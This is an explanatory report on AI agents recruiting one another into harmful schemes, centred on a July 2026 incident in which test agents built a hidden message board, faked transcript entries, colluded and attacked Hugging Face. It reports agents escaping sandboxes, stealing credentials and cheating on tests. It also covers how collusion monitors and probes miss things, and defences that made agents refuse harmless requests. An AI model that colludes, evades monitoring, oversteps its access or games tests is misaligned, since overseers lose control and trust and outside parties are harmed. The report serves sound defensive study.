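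Growth more likely slowed at 76 agents because few of those running at the time were in a position to find the board than because targets ran out, as they do in the simple model. Agents found the board while looking for a way around a task. The 76 were only about 6% of the roughly 1,200 agents that eventually used it, and losing 6% of the targets would lower R by only 6%. Many more agents arrived after OpenAI launched new batches on 10 and 11 July, so the growth curve partly reflects OpenAI's launch schedule. The decline also had an outside cause, since a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment on 12 July.

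A shared board also makes R hard to define. In the simple model, each recruit makes a limited number of approaches, but one post on the board could reach every agent that read it, including agents that OpenAI hadn't yet launched when the post was written. The board linked many agents, as the coordinator with nine workers did, but no single agent controlled it.

In the attack on Hugging Face, the estimated number of recruits per participant depends on what counts as recruitment. If the jump in participation from about 20% to over 90% applies to the 533 agents already on the board, about 107 participants became at least 480 within hours. If the original 107 recruited all the newcomers, they averaged about 3.5 recruits each, which would be explosive growth. But only a quarter of the agents whose reasons METR examined mentioned an assignment or a division of labour. If only that share of the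 newcomers was recruited, the average falls to about 0.9, and the process would soon have died out.

Granovetter's model can produce a sudden jump when many agents share the same threshold, but there the number already taking part triggers the jump. On the board, the trigger was news of a success, which simultaneously gave every reader a stronger reason to join. Seeing others join may have added to the effect.

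Other ideas on the same board spread much less. Agents developed a technique for faking entries in their own transcripts and packaged it for others to use, but METR found clear signs of its use in only about 7% of transcripts. Some early experiments with such techniques had apparently crashed the agents that tried them. An idea that reaches every agent therefore won't necessarily take over, because agents still respond to its potential benefits and risks.

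The board's harmless conventions fit the simple model more closely. On 9 July an agent created a mailbox, a folder where others could leave it messages, but nobody used it. About five hours later, another agent independently had the same idea. Its mailbox received some messages, the practice appeared elsewhere, and one agent copied the practice from a mailbox that was seven minutes old. By the end of 13 July, agents had sent more than 19,000 messages through mailboxes. The first introduction may have failed by chance, which can happen even when R is above 1. But the board's main list also kept getting longer, so the second mailbox may have succeeded because agents needed it more.

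## How recruitment can be detected

Recruitment can show up in a single message, in one agent's behaviour or in a pattern across many agents. Each kind of sign requires different data to detect, and each also has innocent explanations.

### Messages, agents and populations

A monitor that checks messages one at a time looks for requests to join something, pass something on or keep quiet about it. It needs a record of every channel the agents use, including shared files and services as well as the official messaging tool. In the flour example, it might flag "don't bid above 40 cents, and don't mention this to the mills". But agents also have honest reasons to make such requests, such as asking another agent to forward an invoice or keep a price confidential.

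Such a monitor will also miss appeals that don't mention a scheme. The July message board began with a plea for ideas, which would look harmless wherever agents are allowed to ask one another for help. And when agents copy what others do, as Vaid's agents did, there may be no appeal to detect.

A monitor of individual agents compares what each agent does with what its principal assigned. It looks for a change of goal soon after contact with another agent, or for work that doesn't serve the task. It needs a record of the assignment, the agent's actions and when the agent read each message. The agent's written reasoning also helps, as with the July agent that dropped its objection after reading "GO".

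An operator who has saved an agent's context can test whether a message made the agent change course, which timing alone can't prove. The operator restarts the agent from the saved point several times, with and without the message. If the agent changes course in eight of ten runs with the message and in one of ten without it, the message is the likely cause.

This kind of monitoring works badly when the scheme resembles the assigned work. The July agents' task was to break into software, so many of their commands would have looked similar whether they were attacking the test program or Hugging Face. Most of them also joined the attack to pass their original test, so they had no new goal to detect.

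Across a population of agents, the signs of recruitment are a communication channel that nobody set up, one sender reaching many agents, or the same phrases and actions appearing in runs that should be independent. To detect these signs, a monitor needs records from all the runs, with comparable times and a reliable way to link messages to senders. It may not need to interpret the messages. For example, OpenAI meant its test agents to work alone, so any message between them was a warning sign.

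METR reports that in July the part of the package service that held the main board contained about 20 million entries, including about 1.2 million messages or pieces of files that agents had posted. From an initial inspection, METR thinks fewer than 5% of the other entries came from ordinary use of the service. A simple check for entries that didn't look like software packages could have revealed the problem without anyone having to read the agents' reasoning.

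Population monitoring is weaker where agents are allowed to communicate. A manager agent contacts many others as part of its job, and a price-fixing ring of two agents is too small to form a pattern. Copies of one model can also choose the same words independently, like the 18 agents that picked the same branch name. An operator therefore needs to know how often copies make the same choices when they can't communicate.

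### Rare events and false alarms

Suppose a monitor catches 95% of recruiting messages and wrongly flags 1% of all others. It reads a million messages, 100 of which are recruiting. It flags 95 of those but also about 10,000 others, so fewer than one flag in 100 is right. Catching the last five recruiting messages would hardly change that. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would help much more, but would still leave about 1,000 false alarms.

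The operator can do better by judging senders. Suppose 50,000 agents sent 20 messages each, and five recruiters sent all 100 of the recruiting messages. The operator investigates only senders with at least three flags. Each recruiter is almost certain to reach three. If the monitor's errors are independent, the chance that an honest sender does so is

1 − 0.99²⁰ − 20(0.01)(0.99¹⁹) − 190(0.01²)(0.99¹⁸) ≈ 0.001

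The three subtracted terms are the chances of getting no flags, one flag and two flags. About 50 honest senders will therefore reach the threshold alongside the five recruiters. One in 11 of these 55 agents is a recruiter, and investigating them is much easier than checking 10,000 messages. Requiring four flags would leave only about two honest senders.

Correlated errors can erase this gain. An agent with one job tends to write similar messages, so a monitor that misreads one of them will probably misread the next. In the extreme case, 1% of honest agents hand out work as their job, and the monitor flags everything they write but nothing from any other honest agent. It still flags 1% of harmless messages, but now about 500 honest senders have 20 flags each. Raising the threshold to four or ten flags wouldn't clear any of them. To clear them, the operator would have to know which agents are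 supposed to hand out work.

A monitor's misses can be correlated. If they are independent, a recruiter that sends 20 messages has almost no chance of escaping notice. If the monitor instead fails on one style of appeal, it may miss every message from a recruiter that writes in that style. Recruiters running the same model are likely to write alike, so the monitor could catch all of them or none.

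### Forecasting from harmless interactions

An operator could also look for vulnerable groups before any recruiter appears. *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (Magistrali and Shani, 2026) tested whether a group's ordinary behaviour shows how far a committed minority could shift it.

Researchers had 12 agents running Llama 3.1 8B judge a security alert. In each encounter, two agents chose at the same time whether to escalate the alert to a human or dismiss it. Their prompt told them they would gain 100 points for matching and lose 50 for differing. Each agent remembered only its last five encounters. After 15 rounds, the researchers replaced some agents with ones that always dismissed the alert.

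From the rounds before the attack, they measured g(d), the average probability that an agent dismissed the alert when it remembered d dismissals by its partners. Let m be the average probability of dismissal among honest agents. If k of the N agents always dismiss, the probability that a partner dismisses is roughly

φ = [(N − k)m + k]/N

The forecast assumes that each of an agent's five memories shows a dismissal with probability φ. It then solves for the value of m that equals the average of g(d), at which the group's behaviour sustains itself.

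Suppose two groups of 12 agents each dismiss 60% of alerts. In the first group, each dismissal an agent remembers raises its chance of dismissing the next alert by 10 percentage points, from 30% with none to 80% with five. In the second, each raises it by 16 points, from 12% to 92%. If three agents in each group start dismissing every alert, the honest agents end up dismissing 68% of alerts in the first group and 80% in the second. An operator that had recorded only the original 60% average would have thought the groups equally vulnerable.

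Magistrali and Shani fixed their main forecasts before running the attacks. They predicted that honest agents would dismiss the alert 59.9%, 65.4% and 68.0% of the time with two, four and five committed agents. The measured rates were 60.6%, 65.8% and 68.5%, all within 0.8 percentage points of the forecasts. Questioning agents one at a time was much less informative, as a prediction based on a single agent overestimated this group's ordinary dismissal rate by 18 percentage points.

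The test was easier than those small errors suggest, because a constant guess of 65% would also have fallen within the researchers' five-point tolerance. The same method stayed within that tolerance for groups of up to 48 agents, but its forecasts tended to be too high. In 8 of 12 conditions, the measured rate fell below the narrower range that the model predicted.

The model also counts dismissals but leaves out the reasons agents give for them. In a test where a rule forbade dismissing the alert, the forecast was off by 3.9 points when the committed agents argued for dismissal. When honest agents could read one another's reasons, dismissals were below the forecast and hardly rose as the researchers added attackers.

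These forecasts predict the average, but not whether or when attackers will capture a group. Magistrali and Shani counted a group as captured when at least 75% of its honest agents had dismissed the alert for three rounds in a row. A group with a lower average can still reach that threshold by chance. The agents also had an explicit reward for agreeing, and all the groups ran the same small model. Agents from three other model families gave such uniform answers that the researchers couldn't fit the method to them. For now, the method can't replace monitoring, but it might help an operator choose which groups to monitor.

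### Reading a model's internal activity

Agents that collude may never write down what they are doing. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026) therefore looked for collusion in activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. They trained probes, small classifiers that take activations as input, on committee discussions in which some agents had secret instructions to collude. They then combined the probes' scores for individual agents into a score for the group.

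The hardest test was a series of blackjack games in which the colluding players passed hidden signals in their public messages. The researchers measured success by AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random colluding case above a random honest one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector. For each of four open models, the best method scored between 0.99 and 1.00. Claude Sonnet, reading only the transcripts, caught 11 of 20 colluding games even after seeing examples from the committee discussions.

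The probes performed worse when agents had started colluding without being told to. This case is also more worrying for text monitors, because in one set of 229 such episodes, the agents put their coordination into words in only two.

A probe can also score well by detecting an instruction to collude rather than collusion itself. In the committee discussions, every colluder had received such an instruction and no honest agent had. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, tested for this problem by adding agents that received the same instruction but refused it. A probe of the kind Rose and colleagues used couldn't tell the colluders from the refusers, with an AUROC of 0.46. Mohsin and Rahman also rebuilt another published type of detector, which flagged 88% of colluders and 85% of refusers.

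They then trained a probe with refusers among its honest examples. The probe separated the two groups perfectly, but its AUROC fell to 0.61 when they removed the instruction and the private messages from the agents' contexts. It had relied mostly on differences in the text, such as a note in the refusers' contexts that they had declined.

To test whether activations also reflect an agent's decision, Mohsin and Rahman gave agents identical invitations and let them choose whether to join; 1,802 joined and 560 refused. A probe trained on their choices still had an AUROC of 0.73 without the invitation in context, so it had detected something about the decision. However, at a threshold that raised false alarms in 1% of honest discussions, it caught only 45% of attempts to collude. If 100 of 100,000 discussions involved collusion, this probe would raise 45 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones.

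Text monitors did worse in the same discussions. In 57% of attempts, none of the colluders argued publicly for their preferred option before the vote. AI judges reading the transcript had an AUROC of 0.97 after the vote but only 0.67 before it. A rule that only checked whether anyone had voted for the colluders' option reached 0.99. A monitor tested only on finished incidents can therefore score very well and still give no warning beforehand.

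Detecting an invitation is useful even if it doesn't reveal the agent's answer. A probe that responds to recruiting messages could identify every agent that a recruiter has approached, and investigators would be able to trace the recruiter from those agents' contexts. But an operator that treated them all as recruits would punish the ones that refused. The method requires access to a model's activations, which a company renting a closed model usually doesn't have.

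### Tracing influence between agents

Once a monitor has flagged an agent, investigators need to find out which other agents influenced it. Ordinary logs often lack this information. *Auditable Agents* (2026) describes a case in which one agent gives a job to a second, which uses an outside service and receives sensitive data. The log records the second agent's request but not who started the job.

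*How Far Does the Poison Travel?* (2026) measured how well different kinds of records help investigators identify the agent that caused a problem. The F1 score, which combines the share of accusations that are right with the share of culprits found, was 0% with the records that one agent protocol keeps by default. It rose to between 83% and 100% with records that linked each result to the agent that used it and to what happened next.

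*AUDITA* (2026) proposes building those links into the messages. Each message carries a signature and cites the earlier messages it relies on, and the system rejects a command that cites nothing. Investigators then test a suspected cause by rerunning the incident from saved checkpoints. The record takes 393 bytes per message, so the roughly 70,000 messages and files on the July board would have needed only about 28 megabytes. But the agents built that board themselves out of folder names, so a record of the approved channels would not have covered it.

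Another problem with replays is that removing one agent changes nothing if another would have done the same. *HANSARD* (2026) therefore compares the effect of removing the whole group with the effects of removing its members one at a time, and treats a large gap as evidence that the harm came from the group. Suppose the harm occurs in 90% of replays with two agents present, in 90% with either one removed, and in only 10% with both removed. The gap is then 80 percentage points. Other methods look for a single responsible agent. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), for example, builds a graph from the log and searches for the agent and step that first made a run go wrong. This approach suits a chain of delegation better than a message board with hundreds of contributors.

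METR had to trace influence in July without such tools. The transcripts showed when each run started and ended but not when the agent took each action, so METR reconstructed those times and checked its method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. METR also couldn't replay the agents' decisions, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the research model behind most of them.

### What OpenAI and Hugging Face noticed

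Monitoring at both companies raised alarms about the agents' activity. OpenAI's technical report shows that the company's alarms mostly concerned network traffic and accounts, with little about what the agents were telling one another.

| Date in 2026 | What someone noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | Agents continued to use the board |
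| 27 June | OpenAI's security tool detected an agent scanning the network | Responders found the board, but on-call staff advised that the run didn't have to stop |
| 4–5 July | The package service failed and OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert | OpenAI found that agents had taken control of the service, then rebuilt it |
| By 13 July | Hugging Face detected an intruder | Hugging Face cut off its access |
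| 19 July | OpenAI's security tool detected unusual activity by internal accounts | OpenAI began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | The two companies connected their investigations |

The alert of 27 June came two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Responders correctly linked the network scan to a security test whose agents were using the package service as a message board, but misjudged what this meant. When the service broke down a week later, the people leading the response didn't know about the board or understand why the messages mattered.

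The outage led to a much more thorough response from OpenAI, which removed the shared login from new runs and blocked the weakness that had given agents control of the service. The rebuild also erased the old board, but agents could still create folders that others could read, and they had a new board by 8 July. OpenAI's list of key events includes no further alert until 19 July, six days after Hugging Face shut the agents out.

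According to the *Security incident disclosure* (2026) from Hugging Face, the target of the attack, a language model sorts the company's security signals, and connecting several of them revealed the intrusion. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* summarises a later report in which the company acknowledged that several of its systems had given signals, but that it hadn't connected them or raised their severity properly during the attack. Both accounts can be true if the connection came late. Agents first extracted private data early on 11 July, and their last recorded action was on the afternoon of 13 July, after Hugging Face had cut their network access.

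The attack also happened on a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests that weekend alerting had been a weakness.

Neither company could see the whole scheme. In its disclosure, Hugging Face described an autonomous agent system but didn't know which model was behind it. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later OpenAI's responders found the stolen credentials, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. Hugging Face had also found the address of OpenAI's package service in its own investigation.

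OpenAI says its current monitoring of agents' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. In July that monitoring focused on internal coding work and didn't cover all research runs. OpenAI also found that its auto-review system, in which a second model checks risky actions before they run, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the transcripts it tested. Both claims are plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI ran these checks after it knew what to look for, and its report doesn't give a false-alarm rate. The decision of 27 June also shows that people can receive a correct alert and still let a run continue.

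### Can an AI monitor be trusted?

Monitoring on this scale depends on AI. METR's analysis of the July transcripts used roughly $400,000 in computing credits, or around $300 per transcript.

A monitor that runs on the same model as the agents it watches may accept the same excuses they do. METR's analysts, which were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, shared a model with the agents they monitored. After one analyst failed to make clear that an agent's code submission to Hugging Face was malicious, METR asked a second to review the case. The second analyst suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because the agent had obtained approval from the message board. The second analyst was treating permission from other agents as a justification, much as the July agents had. METR noticed no deliberate deception, but warned that reading so many transcripts about collusion might have made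 Sol more likely to collude.

The analysts also made more ordinary mistakes. One invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A search found 96 transcripts in which agents had faked some entries, but missed the faked entries of PHASEONE10841, the agent that started the board. Results also varied with the wording of the question. A strict search found that about 20% of agents had shown interest in tampering with their transcripts, while earlier, looser searches put the figure at around 50%. METR thinks a competent human with enough time would have avoided most of these errors.

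Adding a second monitor helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If two monitors each miss 5% of recruiting messages independently, only 0.25% of messages will get past both. Two copies that fail on the same messages will still miss 5%. A little direct evidence suggests that a monitor can do better when it runs a different model from the agents. The agents in Mohsin and Rahman's discussions ran on Qwen3-14B. At a 1% false-alarm rate, a judge running the same model caught 10% of attempts to collude before the vote, while one running Mistral-Small-24B caught 25%. However, the two judges had the same AUROC, and the second judge's larger model could explain the difference in detection.

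A monitor also has to process harmful material without refusing. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, their safeguards blocked its requests because they contained real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open model it could run on its own computers, and reconstructed more than 17,000 events in hours instead of days. METR had a similar problem until OpenAI gave it access to Sol without the filters against hacking. Hugging Face advises other companies to choose and test a model for this work before they need it.

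## How recruitment can be prevented or contained

Recruitment can fail at any step, so an operator can choose where to interrupt it. Some measures keep a recruiter from reaching a target. Others depend on how the target responds, and these can make the target less likely to help with ordinary work.

### Closing channels and checking who is speaking

Agents that have no reason to communicate should have no way to do so. OpenAI intended to prevent such communication in July, but its package service carried messages between agents. Any service that stores one agent's requests and shows them to another can do the same.

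Blocking the main message board would not have been enough, because agents could have moved to other routes. OpenAI estimates that the board carried at least 95% of the unsanctioned messages sent through the service, but METR reports that agents also left messages in other parts of the service's storage, in the descriptive fields of stored items, and in requests for web pages with invented names. A more thorough fix is to give each run its own copy of the service, so that runs don't share storage.

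OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* recommends several independent controls for each security goal, so that one mistake doesn't expose the whole system. It also advises companies to have their own AI agents attack these controls continually, because routine system changes often create gaps.

Where agents do need to talk, the messaging system should attach the sender's identity and role to each message, so that senders can't choose their own. The July agent that obeyed "GO" would then have seen that the order came from another test agent, though it might still have obeyed. A stronger safeguard is to make risky commands fail unless they carry a permission code that only the principal can issue, so that a peer can't get them through by persuasion alone.

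### Warnings

A brief warning or reminder sometimes makes an agent much more likely to refuse an invitation to join a harmful scheme. A short warning stopped self-propagating text in *Mind Viruses*, and reminding models of their good traits usually reduced the spread of misalignment between them.

Warnings also work better before a cheat has been marked as accepted. In one of Vaid's experiments, an honest teammate posted a chat message that identified the faulty test and repeated the rule against cheating. After this warning, 20% of agents cheated if the team's record showed a cheat but not whether the system had accepted it, compared with 82% if the record marked the cheat as accepted. Repeating the warning also helped when the cheat was unmarked. With no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated, compared with 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

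An operator can also reduce cheating by admitting that the test is broken. Adding a note about the broken test beside an accepted cheat reduced cheating from 86% to 44% for GPT-4.1, but only from 95% to 81% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Vaid recommends that a system accept work only after it passes hidden tests, which would keep most cheats from being approved.

### The cost of suspicion

Warned agents may also refuse requests they should accept. *Multi-Agent Security Tax* (Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues, 2025) measured both effects in a simulated chemistry laboratory. The seven agents there were a manager called Atlas, a robot technician and five specialists. Once the agents had begun work, the researchers sent one specialist an instruction to cause an explosion. The attack counted as successful if any agent ran code that would make the laboratory's robot cause the explosion.

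The researchers compared four defences. Passive instructions told agents to watch for suspicious messages, and active instructions also told them to alert the others. The other two defences, called vaccines, placed a false memory at the start of each agent's history. In one memory, Atlas had ordered the agent to send the laboratory's microscopes to an outside address. In the passive version the agent remembered refusing, and in the active version it also remembered alerting a colleague. None of the defences mentioned explosions.

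The researchers ran the attack 36 times on each of five OpenAI models under each condition, using 12 different wordings. To measure side effects, they gave six odd but harmless requests to each of 30 agents with realistic message histories. The table shows averages across the models.

| Defence | Runs without an explosion | Harmless requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Passive instructions | 87.2% | 52.3% |
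| Active instructions | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Passive vaccine | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Active vaccine | 90.0% | 87.6% |

The active vaccine reduced explosions from 42 to 18 in 180 runs. There were 22 and 23 explosions with the two kinds of instructions, so the vaccine's advantage over them could be due to chance. The difference in drawbacks is much too large to be due to chance, which makes it the better reason to prefer vaccines. The example in a vaccine may show an agent what kind of request to refuse, whereas a general instruction to be careful leaves the agent to guess.

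The averages combine very different results from different models. With active instructions, the newer of two GPT-4o versions prevented every explosion but accepted only 17% of harmless requests, down from 92%. With the same instructions, GPT-3.5 avoided an explosion in 67% of its runs, down from 86%. GPT-4o mini avoided an explosion in half its runs with or without the passive vaccine.

Counting explosions also measures only the final outcome of an attack. When Peigné and colleagues scored the agents' messages, they found that defences reduced the number of messages from compromised agents, by up to 2.8 for GPT-4 Turbo with passive instructions. Agents mostly reworded the attack when they passed it on, and a search for exact copies would have missed these versions.

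The study used simple attacks on models that OpenAI has since replaced, and an agent that declines odd requests might still do its normal job well. Results from some newer models suggest that agents can resist recruitment without losing so much usefulness. Claude Mythos 5, for example, was good both at ignoring a liar and at listening to a dissenter. Mawer (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?*, planted an approved cheat in a code repository and ran Claude Code on it 200 times. Claude Code never copied the cheat, but it never removed it either, so a more susceptible agent could still find it.

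But newer models aren't necessarily more resistant, since GPT-5.6 Luna readily copied cheats. Refusing to copy a cheat is also only half of what the laboratory study measured, and we can't infer from it how the same model would treat an unusual but legitimate request.

### Placing cooperative agents in a group

An operator could also add a few agents that argue for good conduct. *You Only Align Once* (Hsing, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a game between two teams of five. In each of ten rounds, each team discussed whether to cooperate with the other, then decided by majority vote. In an ordinary round, each team gained 3 points if both cooperated and lost 3 if neither did. If only one cooperated, it lost 6 and the other gained 6, so a team always scored higher in that round by not cooperating, whatever the other team chose.

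Teams of ordinary Qwen3-14B models cooperated 24.8% of the time. Replacing one team member with a copy trained on arguments for cooperation that a larger model, Kimi-K2, had written raised cooperation to 62.2%.

Most of that gain seems to have come from what the seed said, since cooperation was 38% when it could only announce its vote. But the content of its training may explain less of the gain than first appears, because a seed trained on general reasoning problems, with nothing about cooperation, raised the rate to 41%. Adding more of these seeds didn't help, while a team made up entirely of cooperative seeds reached 95.6%.

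One seed had even more influence in larger teams. In teams of 10 or 15, it raised cooperation from 40–60% to at least 98%, probably because every teammate heard its arguments. The influence partly outlasted the seeds. When the researchers replaced three seeds with ordinary agents, cooperation fell from 100% to 82.5%, although the team could still see the result of the previous round.

Seeds had much less influence when agents met in private pairs. In a second simulation, 100 agents had to trade sugar and spice to survive. Ordinary agents completed 35% of their trades with one another when there were no seeds, 30% when seeds were 40% of the population, and 38% when they were half. When every agent had the cooperative training, the success rate was 91.5%, but that doesn't show seeds influencing others because there were no ordinary agents to influence.

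A harmful seed can work the same way. When Hsing and colleagues trained one to argue for defection and placed it among agents running Llama 3.1 8B, cooperation fell from 62% to 13%. They tested each kind of seed separately among ordinary agents, so we don't know which would have more influence if both joined the same team.

Hsing and colleagues acknowledge that spreading cooperation is harmful when the norm itself is harmful, so even a cooperative seed could do harm in the wrong setting. For example, "We all do better if nobody breaks ranks" is good advice in this game, but it is also the argument for the flour ring. An operator would have to train seeds to consider people outside the group, such as the mills, and control who else can address the group.

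### Changing what agents gain

An operator can also discourage recruiting by paying for results instead of recruits and by taking back the gains from any scheme it exposes. In the earlier example with unlimited commission, an approach had an expected gain of 3.75 and an expected cost of 2.2. If the operator exposes a share x of schemes and recovers everything the recruiter earned, the expected gain falls to 3.75(1 − x). Recruiting stops being worthwhile only when x is above about 41%, so repayment also needs good detection. In training, the operator has to take back the reward before the developer updates the model, because after the update the reward has already shaped the agent's successors.

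Giving agents credit for reporting recruitment attempts would increase the risk to recruiters. In the earlier example of a recruiter that approaches eight targets, raising each target's chance of reporting from 5% to 20% would raise the recruiter's risk of exposure from about 34% to 83%.

Agents also need somewhere to report. In *Fragments*, Fowler (2026) recounts a conversation in which Ezra Klein and Helen Toner remarked that the agents never told OpenAI's staff about the board or asked whether they wanted this coordination. A reporting tool in every run that used none of the agent's budget would make it easier for agents to tell staff.

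Rewarding every report would lead agents to file false ones, just as rewarding recruitment leads them to invent recruits. Suppose an agent gains 4 points for a confirmed report and loses 1 for an unfounded one. An agent that cares only about points will report when it thinks it has more than a 20% chance of being right. The operator can raise or lower that threshold by changing the penalty. But two agents could still stage an invitation so that one could report it, unless the inviter loses more points than the reporter gains.

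Agents might also use a reporting system to influence training. In *Social Sanction Gaming gives Multi-Agent AIs Powerful Control over their Reinforcement*, Khoriaty and Riché (2026) warn that agents could affect what the next model learns by helping runs whose behaviour they prefer and hindering others. They call the idea speculative, but it is still a reason to have investigators confirm a report before it changes another agent's reward.

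Many of the July agents had no honest way to score on an impossible task. OpenAI found a similar problem in training. An agent had to give a social media post a particular update time, but its interface couldn't set one. The agent eventually gave itself full control of the computer and changed the time, and the training rewarded it.

An operator could instead give credit for correctly declaring a task impossible. The credit has to be small enough that agents don't abandon difficult tasks. If solving a task earns 1 point and declaring it impossible always earns 0.3, an agent scores better by giving up whenever it estimates its chance of success at less than 30%. Mixing in tasks known to be impossible would let the operator check declarations and give credit only for correct ones.

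Permission to stop is not enough by itself to prevent cheating. Vaid's agents were allowed to stop, but the record marked code as accepted only if it passed the visible tests. When the record contained an accepted cheat, 81 of 84 agents cheated, and 78 of 84 did when it also contained a note from an honest teammate that had stopped.

### Quarantine, cleaning and limits on reach

Once an agent has joined a scheme, the operator should cut off its messages but keep its context, which shows who recruited it and whom it contacted. Speed matters most at the start. The July board initially doubled every 30 minutes, and at that pace the five and a half hours OpenAI took to begin stopping its tests on 19 July would allow eleven doublings.

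On 27 June, staff let the run continue. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI will now alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem and automatically pause the work if nobody resolves it.

Restarting an agent removes most of what it picked up in conversation, but not what it saved to its files. So the operator has to restore those files from a clean copy and prevent agents from editing them. The operator has to do the same for shared storage, because the agents in the 19 July incident regained access with keys that earlier agents had left behind.

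Harmful examples should also be removed, because some of Vaid's agents copied even cheats that had been rejected. Vaid suggests testing whether removing the rejected work would stop the copying.

Limiting how many agents each agent can reach can stop a scheme that gets past every other defense. If 15% of approaches succeed, a limit of six new contacts per agent keeps R, the average number of agents each recruit brings in, at or below 0.9, and the scheme should die out. A contact limit fails on a shared board, where one post can reach every reader, so the operator has to limit the number of readers instead, for instance by dividing 1,000 agents into 100 groups of ten that cannot communicate with each other.

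Davenport (2026), in *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, goes further by proposing to outlaw large swarms, because he thinks people can supervise perhaps fewer than ten agents. A ban would also rule out useful work, such as the 45-agent search for software flaws. Sealed groups would keep some of the benefit, but they could not share discoveries with one another.

### Agents that hold firm

Developers could try to train agents to keep to their assigned goal whatever their peers say, but such agents may also be harder to correct. In another false memory that Peigné and colleagues used, a message labelled as coming from a human ordered an evacuation because of possible contamination. The agent found the message suspicious and decided to check it first. Checking is sensible if the message is fake, but the delay could endanger people if the evacuation is real. The test of harmless requests couldn't show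 how the vaccine affected obedience in a real emergency.

Persistence in pursuing a goal can draw an agent into a scheme. OpenAI found that its July agents, which it had trained to be persistent, rarely gave up on a task. An agent that cared less about finishing would have had less reason to use the stolen data. Training agents to resist others can also make them combative, as it apparently did with earlier Claude models in the vending simulation.

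A more promising approach is to train agents to consider factual claims from other agents but be strict about whose authority they accept. If another buyer says that a mill has run out of flour, the bakery's agent should take this into account and check it if it can. It should not accept that buyer's permission to break the law, so under this rule "GO" would have had no effect in July.

The rule works less well against false claims that an agent can't check, such as the assurance that KAM1196A had no score left to lose. Agents that follow the rule also stay open to correction only if they can recognise their principal, so the messaging system must reliably show who is speaking.

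### Judgement or rules

One argument for relying on agents' own judgement is that no operator foresees every channel or scheme. OpenAI's sandbox failed because agents found weaknesses that nobody had known about. An agent that recognises a harmful invitation can refuse it on any channel, as Claude Opus 5.5 did when it refused to fix prices. Agents can also protect one another. In *Mind Viruses*, agents that had been warned persuaded infected ones to clean up their files.

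The July incident is the best evidence against relying on agents' judgement alone, since most agents on the board joined the attack even though they recognised it was outside their task. Models that behave well alone can also behave worse in a group. Anthropic compared single agents with teams on 12 tasks where a business goal conflicted with an ethical one, such as building a news recommender that attracts views without spreading misinformation. The teams consistently did better on the business goal and worse on ethics.

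This supports changing the agents' environment, for example with a permission system, which can't be persuaded by an argument. Bariach (2026) argues in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* that safety will depend on the environment that agents share. OpenAI's production safeguards combine instructions to the model with safeguards in the software around it.

In *How to control an agent swarm*, which discusses whistleblowing and civic reminders, Krishnan (2026) writes that such guardrails would mostly have stopped the July attack, but that they don't show whether the agents still wanted to carry it out. If they did, one gap in the guardrails could be enough for them to attack.

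A large group of agents is much more likely to find such a gap. Suppose each agent that attacks a barrier has a 0.1% chance of getting through, independently of the others. With 700 attackers, there is a 50% chance that at least one succeeds, and it can then tell the rest how. If better judgement leads nine in ten to refuse to take part, the chance falls to about 7%. Judgement and rules therefore work better together than alone, as long as the same message can't defeat both.

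Environmental rules also apply only to systems the operator controls. Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, expects a few platforms to govern their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between them. The bakery chain can isolate its own agent or restore that agent's files, but it can't do either to the rival's agent. If the mills' portal lets the two agents talk, the bakery's only protection may be its own agent's refusal to take part.
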